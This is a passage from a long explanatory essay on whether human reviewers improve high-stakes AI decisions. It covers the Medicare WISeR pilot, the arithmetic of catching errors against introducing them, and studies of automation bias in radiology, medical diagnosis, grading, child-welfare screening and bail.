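# Human review of high-stakes AI decisions, and whether reviewers have reason to do it well

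## What human review of an AI recommendation is meant to do

In human review of an AI decision, an AI system proposes a decision about a particular person or case, and a person must accept or change the proposal before it takes effect. The proposal is the recommendation, the person who checks it is the reviewer, and a reviewer's decision that departs from it is an override. Hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies use human review where a mistake could deprive someone of treatment, a job or an income. Lawmakers also favour it. Ben Green's analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, summarised in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. The evidence on whether reviewers improve decisions is mixed.

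### One refusal, from request to letter

Since January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has run a pilot called WISeR in six states for Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people. Private technology companies review requests for procedures that CMS considers prone to waste and fraud. Suppose a surgeon in Ohio wants to perform one of these procedures, an arthroscopy on an arthritic knee.

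The surgeon's office sends in the diagnosis and procedure codes with recent visit notes, scans and the history of earlier treatment. The company checks that the request falls within the pilot, then uses its own clinicians and what CMS calls "enhanced technology" to compare the file with Medicare's coverage criteria. If the file meets them, the surgeon gets a provisional approval, good for 120 days. CMS wants these approvals to be automatic wherever possible, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. If the file seems to fall short, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to carry out a medical review and confirm that the request fails the criteria before the company may refuse it. The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail and normally goes out within three days of the request. The surgeon can resubmit as often as he likes and ask to discuss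 the case with a clinician who knows the specialty. He can also operate anyway, let Medicare deny the claim, and appeal.

The clinician's confirmation is therefore the patient's main protection before the letter goes out. CMS insists that a licensed clinician, not a machine, makes any recommendation to refuse. It is less clear what the clinician sees on the screen at that point. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued for records of the pilot, writes that little is known about the AI systems the companies use. Forming a view from an unmarked file is a different job from reviewing one that software has already marked as failing, even if the clinician signs the same letter in both cases.

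Her employer also has a financial stake in the decision. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, the companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim, but they lose their payment for that case if the patient wins on appeal. The pilot was still running in November 2026, on stopgap funding that expires on December 11.

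### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

The clinician works "in the loop", meaning that no refusal takes effect until she approves it. A person "on the loop", such as the safety driver in a self-driving test car, lets the system act by itself, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

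Auditors come later still, examining decisions already in force and often only a sample of them. This may be the only practical check for a welfare office with a huge caseload, but the harm may have happened by then, and the EDPS adds that people outside the sample can suffer errors that nobody notices. But auditors can see patterns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, where people study many decisions together and may retrain or redesign the system. It adds a third layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. CMS did something similar in March 2026 when, Hanson reports, it wrote to the company handling requests in Washington state about "denial patterns that raise questions", which a clinician confirming one refusal at a time would have struggled to notice.

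Deployers, the organisations that use an AI model to make decisions and employ or hire the reviewers, can combine these arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining them according to the stakes, with a person in the loop for cases above a set value or for vulnerable groups. WISeR instead goes by the outcome, requiring a clinician to review every refusal but not approvals.

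### What the reviewer is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely say what they want that human to do. The paper lists nine possible roles, some of which have little to do with improving decisions, such as deliberately slowing a process down or preserving a job.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. For a time, Michigan's unemployment agency let its MIDAS system handle fraud cases with no human involvement. The system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong. Among cases that a human had reviewed, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much the reviewers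 helped. A review process that leaves 44% of fraud accusations false is also a poor model to follow.

Reviewers can also add context. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but a physician who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should see that the estimate does not apply to that patient.

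Human review is also meant to provide someone who is answerable for the decision. A patient who loses cover may want a person who can give reasons and stand by them. Humans are good at giving reasons, but a reviewer can produce an explanation for a recommendation without understanding its basis, which Crootof and colleagues regard as little more than rationalisation after the fact. Being answerable also takes knowledge and a real choice. In the drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A deployer that puts a reviewer's name on a decision she could not have changed provides someone to blame, but not someone who can answer for the decision.

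These purposes can come apart. A clinician might explain every refusal with patience and tact and never reverse a wrong one.

### Automation bias and the five conditions

The best-known way for review to fail is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice. For example, the software marks the knee request as failing, and the clinician confirms the refusal even though a scan in the file shows that the request qualifies. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. A clinician who checks only the passages the software highlighted will miss a gap in the file that the software overlooked. Where the system issues approvals automatically, such problems can go unnoticed without any reviewer being careless,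 because no one reviews the approvals.

Sterz and colleagues note that when an AI system is usually right, it is rational for reviewers to give their attention to other work. But the habit of following the system carries over to cases where it is wrong.

Meaningful review, the kind that can be expected to change a wrong recommendation, therefore requires a reviewer with information, competence, time, authority and motive, as well as a way to override the software. In the knee case, the reviewer needs the full record and some idea of how the software reached its result and where it tends to go wrong. She needs to know enough about knees to disagree with it. It is hard to tell from outside how much time she has, because the three-day limit covers the whole determination, and she might spend twenty minutes of it reading or only one. She needs the authority to approve the request and have the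 approval stand. She also has to want to get the answer right, even though she works for a company that earns money when requests fail.

These five conditions overlap with a stricter philosophical account by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has the causal power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Authority, information and motive closely match three of these requirements. Competence and time matter indirectly. A reviewer with a few seconds per case cannot learn what she needs to know, and in extreme cases cannot intervene before it is too late. Self-control, which in this account includes staying attentive through dull work, has no exact counterpart among the five conditions but depends on most of them. Sterz and colleagues also warn about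 "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. A specialist with the complete file, a free hour and the authority to make the final decision will still approve a mistaken refusal if she has no motivation to check it.

### When review reduces errors

Even a conscientious reviewer makes mistakes of her own, and some of her overrides will spoil recommendations that were right. Whether review reduces errors on balance is a matter of arithmetic. Assume that every case has a right answer. Let *p* be the AI error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let *q* be the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Let *r* be the harmful override rate, the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly changes. The errors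 left at the end are the AI's errors that she missed plus the new ones that she made, so the final error rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

If an AI's recommendations are wrong in a share *p* of cases, the error rate without review is *p*. A reviewer may correct a share *q* of the wrong recommendations and replace a share *r* of the right ones with wrong ones. Review reduces errors only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means *pq* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*r*.

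Suppose an AI makes recommendations in 10,000 cases and 5% of them are wrong (*p*). The reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong recommendations (*q*) and mistakenly changes 2% of the correct ones (*r*). The AI makes 500 errors, of which she corrects 150, but she also introduces 190 new ones by changing correct recommendations. That leaves 540 errors, 40 more than without review. Because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, her review reduces errors only if her detection rate is more than 19 times her harmful override rate.

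With the same 10,000 cases and the same 5% AI error rate, other reviewers would do better or worse:

| Detection rate (*q*) | Harmful override rate (*r*) | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 30% | 1% | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 30% | 2% | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 60% | 2% | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 60% | 4% | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| 90% | 4% | 450 | 380 | 430 |

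The reviewer in the top row approves every recommendation. This changes no decisions, but it still gives better results than the reviewer in the original example achieves. To do as well, the reviewer in the original example would have to raise her detection rate to 38% or cut her harmful overrides to about 1.6%.

Telling a reviewer to be more sceptical may not help. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to intervene. If the reviewer simply demands less evidence before overriding, she will catch more errors but also spoil more good recommendations. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. If she goes from catching 30% of the errors and spoiling 2% of the good recommendations to catching 60% and spoiling 4%, the number of errors left after review rises from 540 to 580. Better information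 or more skill could help her catch more errors without spoiling more good recommendations.

Whether review reduces errors depends on the quality of the AI as well as the quality of the reviewer. The condition is equivalent to *p* > *r*/(*q* + *r*), so the reviewer in the example reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above 6.25%. She cuts 2,000 errors to 1,560 when the AI errs in 20% of cases, but raises 100 errors to 268 when it errs in 1%. A reviewer who reduces errors with one model can therefore add them with a better one, even if she works exactly as before. In practice, her two rates would probably change too, because a better model's remaining errors are harder to spot and reviewers trust it more.

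The share of recommendations that reviewers accept is the easiest figure for a deployer to collect, but it does not show any of this. The reviewer in the example accepts 96.6%. Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites. Such a high rate is consistent with either sensible use of a good tool or blind deference, and somebody has to find out which recommendations were wrong to distinguish the two.

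The count also gives every error the same weight, though errors can differ greatly in harm. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment with a clinic that misses a breast cancer. The reviewer corrects 150 errors and adds 190, so she still reduces total harm if the errors she corrects would have done, on average, more than about 1.27 times as much harm as the ones she adds. In WISeR, the required check applies to refusals, so an override turns a refusal into an approval. A correct override gets a patient treatment that Medicare covers, while a mistaken one spends public money on a procedure that fails the criteria and may expose the patient to pain, bleeding or infection for no benefit. Error rates cannot determine how many mistaken approvals are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal, because that is a medical and political judgment.

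## How reviewers come to accept wrong recommendations

The detection rate *q* depends first on whether the reviewer looks closely enough to notice an error. Psychologists began studying this in aviation. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions even when reliable gauges contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, reprints a passage in which Skitka and her colleagues write that people with automated cues seem less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

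In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey recast the problem of accepting wrong recommendations as one of attention. A busy operator gives less attention to a system that seems reliable, and even an operator who looks at the right gauge may not take in what it shows. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that researchers now often understand automation bias as missing or misplaced attention.

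### How attention fails

When software has marked a knee request as failing, the clinician who opens it starts with that answer in mind. The mark acts as an anchor, and she usually adjusts too little from it as she reads.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would correct a wrong grade. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and entered the grade it deserved. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers only had to count. The proposed grade was always wrong. Half the exercises had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and the other half had one and deserved a 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others read that an AI system had.

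Many teachers did not fully correct the proposed grade. When the proposal was a harsh 5, their final grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if it came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences among the teachers, the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was a lenient 5, their final grades were 1.8 to 1.9 points off, and the label made no reliable difference. So the teachers corrected harsh grades more fully than lenient ones, but the AI label reliably reduced their corrections only when the proposed grade was too harsh. Much of the remaining error was not due to AI, since it also occurred when the proposal came from a colleague.

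Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, though the explanation may be right. Teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one whether the grade was harsh or lenient, and they gave these ratings after grading. They also had nothing to gain or lose from the grade they chose, because the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each finished survey, whatever the grade.

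An anchor does more harm when the reviewer stops searching the file early, as reviewers often do. Eye-tracking can show this. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions. With the AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent a second longer on the lesion. Looking at less of the image is a good strategy when the AI points to the right part, and the radiologists' accuracy improved from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

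The same habit becomes dangerous when the AI marks nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong in 28 of them. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the AI. Their eyes also settled on fewer points, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. This drop is small compared with the drop in detection, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. However, the readers had little experience of working with AI, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, and all of them did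 the unaided round first.

An AI can also make reviewers more confident without making them re-examine the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, then saw an AI's output and could revise their assessments. Residents who changed a rating gave mixed reasons, often that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. Residents who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

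The problem is worse when wrong recommendations are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy without any AI. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed 51.1% of them. They had come to expect healthy cells and wanted more evidence before calling one cancerous. Inattention alone would not explain the misses, because the students also raised fewer false alarms than when cancerous cells were common. Researchers have found this "low-prevalence effect" in trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as stubborn.

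A second opinion may not help. Epping and colleagues took the majority vote of seven students on each image. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the majority vote missed even more of them than the average student did. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it.

Reviewers are looking for the AI's mistakes, which become rarer as the AI improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), participants searched images for a target letter with the help of boxes drawn by a mock AI. As the boxes became more accurate, participants got faster and were right more often overall, but they also stopped checking the letter inside each box and accepted more of the boxes that were wrong.

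A reviewer can fail in all of these ways while trying her best, but she can also decide that a check is not worth the effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. The effort of fixing an error should not affect someone who hasn't seen it, so at least part of that failure looks like a choice. An observer can't easily tell an inattentive reviewer from one who is saving effort, because both press "accept", but a reminder to look harder can be expected to help only the inattentive one.

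### What wrong advice does to decisions

Doctors trained to use AI still lose accuracy when its advice is bad. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations without errors and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

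Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was also correct in a smaller share of cases, by 18 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include people who may never have seen the flawed advice.

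Automation bias accounts for only part of the 14-point gap in Qazi's trial. The comparison group had good advice on every case, while the treatment group had bad advice instead on three, so the gap also reflects the loss of good advice. A physician who would have got one of those cases wrong alone, and also got it wrong with the bad advice, adds to the gap even though the AI did not mislead her. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a stricter measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, counting only cases in which a person had the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. This requires recording the person's answer before they see the advice, which Qazi's trial did not do.

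The error rates in these experiments are also artificially high. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the treatment group's cases, and Taib and colleagues included so many mammograms that the commercial AI got wrong that it erred on 47% of the test set. The researchers needed many errors to measure the bias with a few dozen participants, but their results don't show how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations in ordinary practice. The bias could be weaker there, because reviewers have more information than a vignette provides, or stronger, because errors are rarer.

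*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) comes closer to a realistic error rate, with the AI departing from the reference answer in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in about three quarters of its false alarms. Yet with the AI's help they rose from 68.9% to 90.0% on the same kind of accuracy measure that Gommers and colleagues used, and saved 17 seconds per image. Readers who catch only about a quarter of an AI's mistakes can still do much better with it if they would have made more mistakes alone. But comparing readers with and without the AI doesn't show whether they improved on the AI alone, which is what matters for a rule requiring human review.

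In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked the output of an AI system that rates videos of teaching, into which the researchers had placed known errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every disagreement had become an override, then by the arithmetic of the previous section, their review would have reduced errors only for an AI that was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. But disagreement often did not become an override, because the experts could often tell that something was wrong and still left their rating unchanged. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a wrong output (21%) than after seeing a correct one (17%).

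Evidence from working hospitals is thinner but somewhat more encouraging. *Black Box Warning* recounts a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners. They caught the other three quarters of the errors, a much better rate than in most of the laboratory studies. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they caught.

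### Whether expertise protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
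|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, cautions against applying these figures to practice because the AI was simulated. As in Qazi's trial, the gap between the columns reflects the help from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

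Experienced reviewers seem to resist some AI errors better than inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues found that when the AI suggested too high a level of suspicion, inexperienced radiologists moved towards it more than three times as far as very experienced ones. A 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had a similar result. Nine readers looked at scans on which the AI had flagged an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without it.

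The experienced readers in Taib's study also handled false alarms well. They correctly cleared 39% of the cases in which the AI raised one, compared with 21% when they read without it. They were misled when the AI failed to flag a cancer. A plausible reason is that a false alarm gives an expert something to examine. She can look at the marked spot and recognise a harmless calcification. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark, so she finds it only if she carries out the full search that the AI has made seem unnecessary. Each study had only nine or ten readers, so this pattern needs further testing. If it holds, a deployer that relies on senior staff should worry most about what its software fails to flag.

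Familiarity with technology does not make up for a lack of experience. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School emphasised this finding, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for the teachers they were compared with. It is safer to conclude only that these teachers showed no sign of being less influenced by the label.

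Junior staff also have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a Taiwanese study in which the least experienced readers improved most with AI, alongside Dratsch's finding that they are the most easily misled. A hospital that keeps trainees from using AI, so that its errors don't mislead them, also gives up the largest benefit.

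### Good advice, rejected

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which access to an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. One reason was that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both rest partly on the same image.

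Physicians have made similarly poor use of language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, yet the physicians who had it gained almost nothing from it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so physicians who used them this poorly now would miss out on more.

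Suspicion of the AI helped reviewers catch its errors in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists acted as second readers on the mammograms of 220 women, checking a first reading from either another radiologist or an AI. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, but they also dismissed 13 of the AI's findings that were real cancers. They may have been warier than usual because they had a one-page summary of the AI's common failures and because it raised many false alarms.

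The study's counts can be used to calculate how often reviewers corrected errors and how often they introduced them, which most experiments leave out. Across 1,760 readings by human and AI first readers combined, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings (a detection rate of 48%) and changed 68 of 1,314 right readings to wrong ones (a harmful override rate of 5%). Review therefore reduced the number of errors from 446 to 301, so it was worth having, at least with first readers who were wrong a quarter of the time. But most of the corrections removed false alarms. The second readers caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed.

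Reviewers both follow bad advice and reject good advice when they can't tell which is which. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) gives an example of reviewers telling them apart better. When at least five of the seven radiologists in the study disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. A reviewer working alone doesn't have that kind of signal about which of her doubts to trust. A remedy therefore has to help her recognize which recommendations to doubt, rather than just make her doubt more of them.

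### Judging first

One popular proposal is to have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the recommendation. The recommendation then can't influence her initial judgment, and she has something to compare it with. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that this reduces overreliance.

Participants did badly in a more demanding test, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI assisting them had been 96% accurate in validation. During the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half of the participants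 saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs.

Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer did not slow the decline. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The initial answers of those who judged first stayed about as accurate throughout, but their final accuracy fell because they abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's.

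Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their own classifications dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. This was a small study of an AI whose reliability collapsed within about an hour, and in the last block the sound and the picture came from different recordings, which may itself have confused people. The study doesn't overturn the earlier findings, but it suggests that a first judgment protects a reviewer only if she has some reason to stand by it.

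Judging first also takes more time, because the reviewer has to decide every case twice. Gommers' radiologists took 29.4 seconds per examination alone and 30.8 seconds with the AI. Doing both in full would take about a minute, twice as long as a single reading, though the second look would presumably be faster. This may defeat the purpose for a deployer that bought the software to save time. But Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessment may also help doctors keep their skills, and an auditor can use the recorded first answers to count how often reviewers gave up a correct judgment.

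### Warnings and prompts

Prompts that help reviewers judge when to doubt the advice have done better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested possible remedies in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up to their earlier trial. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

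The gain is real but could be quite small, given the interval, and it may not come from reflection. The traffic light gives the physician new information by showing how three other models assessed the advice, so she could do well by following it without thinking any harder. This would still be useful and take only a glance, but she would then be relying on the other models. When all of the models share a mistake, the light turns green and gives her even more reason to accept the wrong recommendation.

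Simpler messages may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports experiments in which people took on less of an AI's bias when warned that it can make mistakes, although the participants were laypeople doing a mock medical task. In the breast screening study by Sossavi and colleagues, half of the second readings came with a note saying whether a human or an AI had done the first. When the AI had done it, the note raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Such a note takes no extra time, and a deployer whose screen hides the origin of a recommendation could add one right away.

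### Smaller caseloads

The argument for limiting the number of cases per reviewer is mostly theoretical, with little direct evidence behind it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) contends that even well-motivated reviewers can do only a limited amount of checking, and that a more accurate AI doesn't remove this constraint, because its remaining errors are harder to find and someone still has to act on every output. Research on time pressure, which should settle the question, has produced conflicting results. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

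Reviewers may also not use the extra time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they found fell by 7%. They could have spent the eight seconds they saved on a more careful search, but they moved on to the next case instead.

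A cap also leaves errors just as rare. A clinician who reviews 50 files a day instead of 100 has twice as long for each, but if 1% of the recommendations are wrong, she now sees a mistake every other day on average instead of daily. To make errors more common among her cases, the deployer would have to send her the doubtful ones and let software decide the rest. Even then, the cases she needs to catch can still be rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who did much of the original work on rare targets, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer. If an AI removed half of the cases, all of them healthy, the rate among the radiologist's remaining cases would be 0.8%.

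## What the reviewer knows that the AI does not

Attention only helps a reviewer who has something to check the recommendation against. Suppose the clinician in the knee case sees only a score giving a 92% chance that the request fails Medicare's criteria. Even if she distrusts the score, she cannot tell which requests with that score the software got wrong. Her overrides are guesses, so she overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. By the arithmetic in the first section, guessing reduces errors only if the software is wrong on more than half of these requests, and if the 92% is accurate, it is wrong on 8% of them.

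A reviewer with the whole file open might find a scanned letter that the software couldn't read, showing that the patient has already tried physiotherapy. If she can phone the surgeon or the patient, she may learn things that nobody wrote down. Economists call facts that the person has and the algorithm lacks "private information". A reviewer can also add skill, for example by reading a scan better than the software does. However hard she tries, she can't improve on the AI without private information or greater skill, and she also has to know when her own view should outweigh the recommendation.

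### The score, the file and the person

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what experienced staff do with wrong scores in real cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers at the county's child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated, from public records, how likely a child was to be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score reached 18, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Some of the model's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the workers sometimes saw a miscalculated score. The researchers later worked out the correct scores.

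The workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than they matched the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers' visits to the families supported these decisions. In the same score range, more than half of the investigated reports with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

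The workers had paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that belonged in the highest-risk group. They were less good at resisting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly told them to investigate, they did so 57% of the time, compared with 66% of the time across all its instructions to investigate. Lower on the scale, scores that were too high had little clear effect on their decisions.

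De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to other information was a key reason for the workers' success. The workers knew what was said on the call and could look up the county's records themselves. If a faulty query left a family's child welfare history out of the model's input, the workers could still find it in the records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages, because it looks back at a single workplace where everyone had them. It also counts a score as wrong when the score differs from what the model would have produced from correct data. So it shows that reviewers can notice the effects of bad data, which is easier than making better predictions than a model that works properly.

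Access to a file doesn't guarantee this result. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. The officers overrode it only slightly more often than before, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse their decisions to release. An officer who knew a good reason to release someone could have little effect if her supervisor sided with the tool.

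### Knowing when to depart from the algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city had less information than the Allegheny workers. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. The report gave an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain, along with facts the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or an official's note about mental illness. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

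*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares 62 of these judges with the algorithm, using 37,855 cases. The law gave the judges the narrow task of releasing most people while limiting "misconduct", meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. A lenient judge may see more misconduct because she releases riskier people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct there would have been if the 80% the algorithm rated safest had been released instead. On this test, a judge does better or worse than the algorithm only if she ranks defendants differently.

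Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The researchers therefore used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift. Some judges released many more people than others, so the researchers could estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

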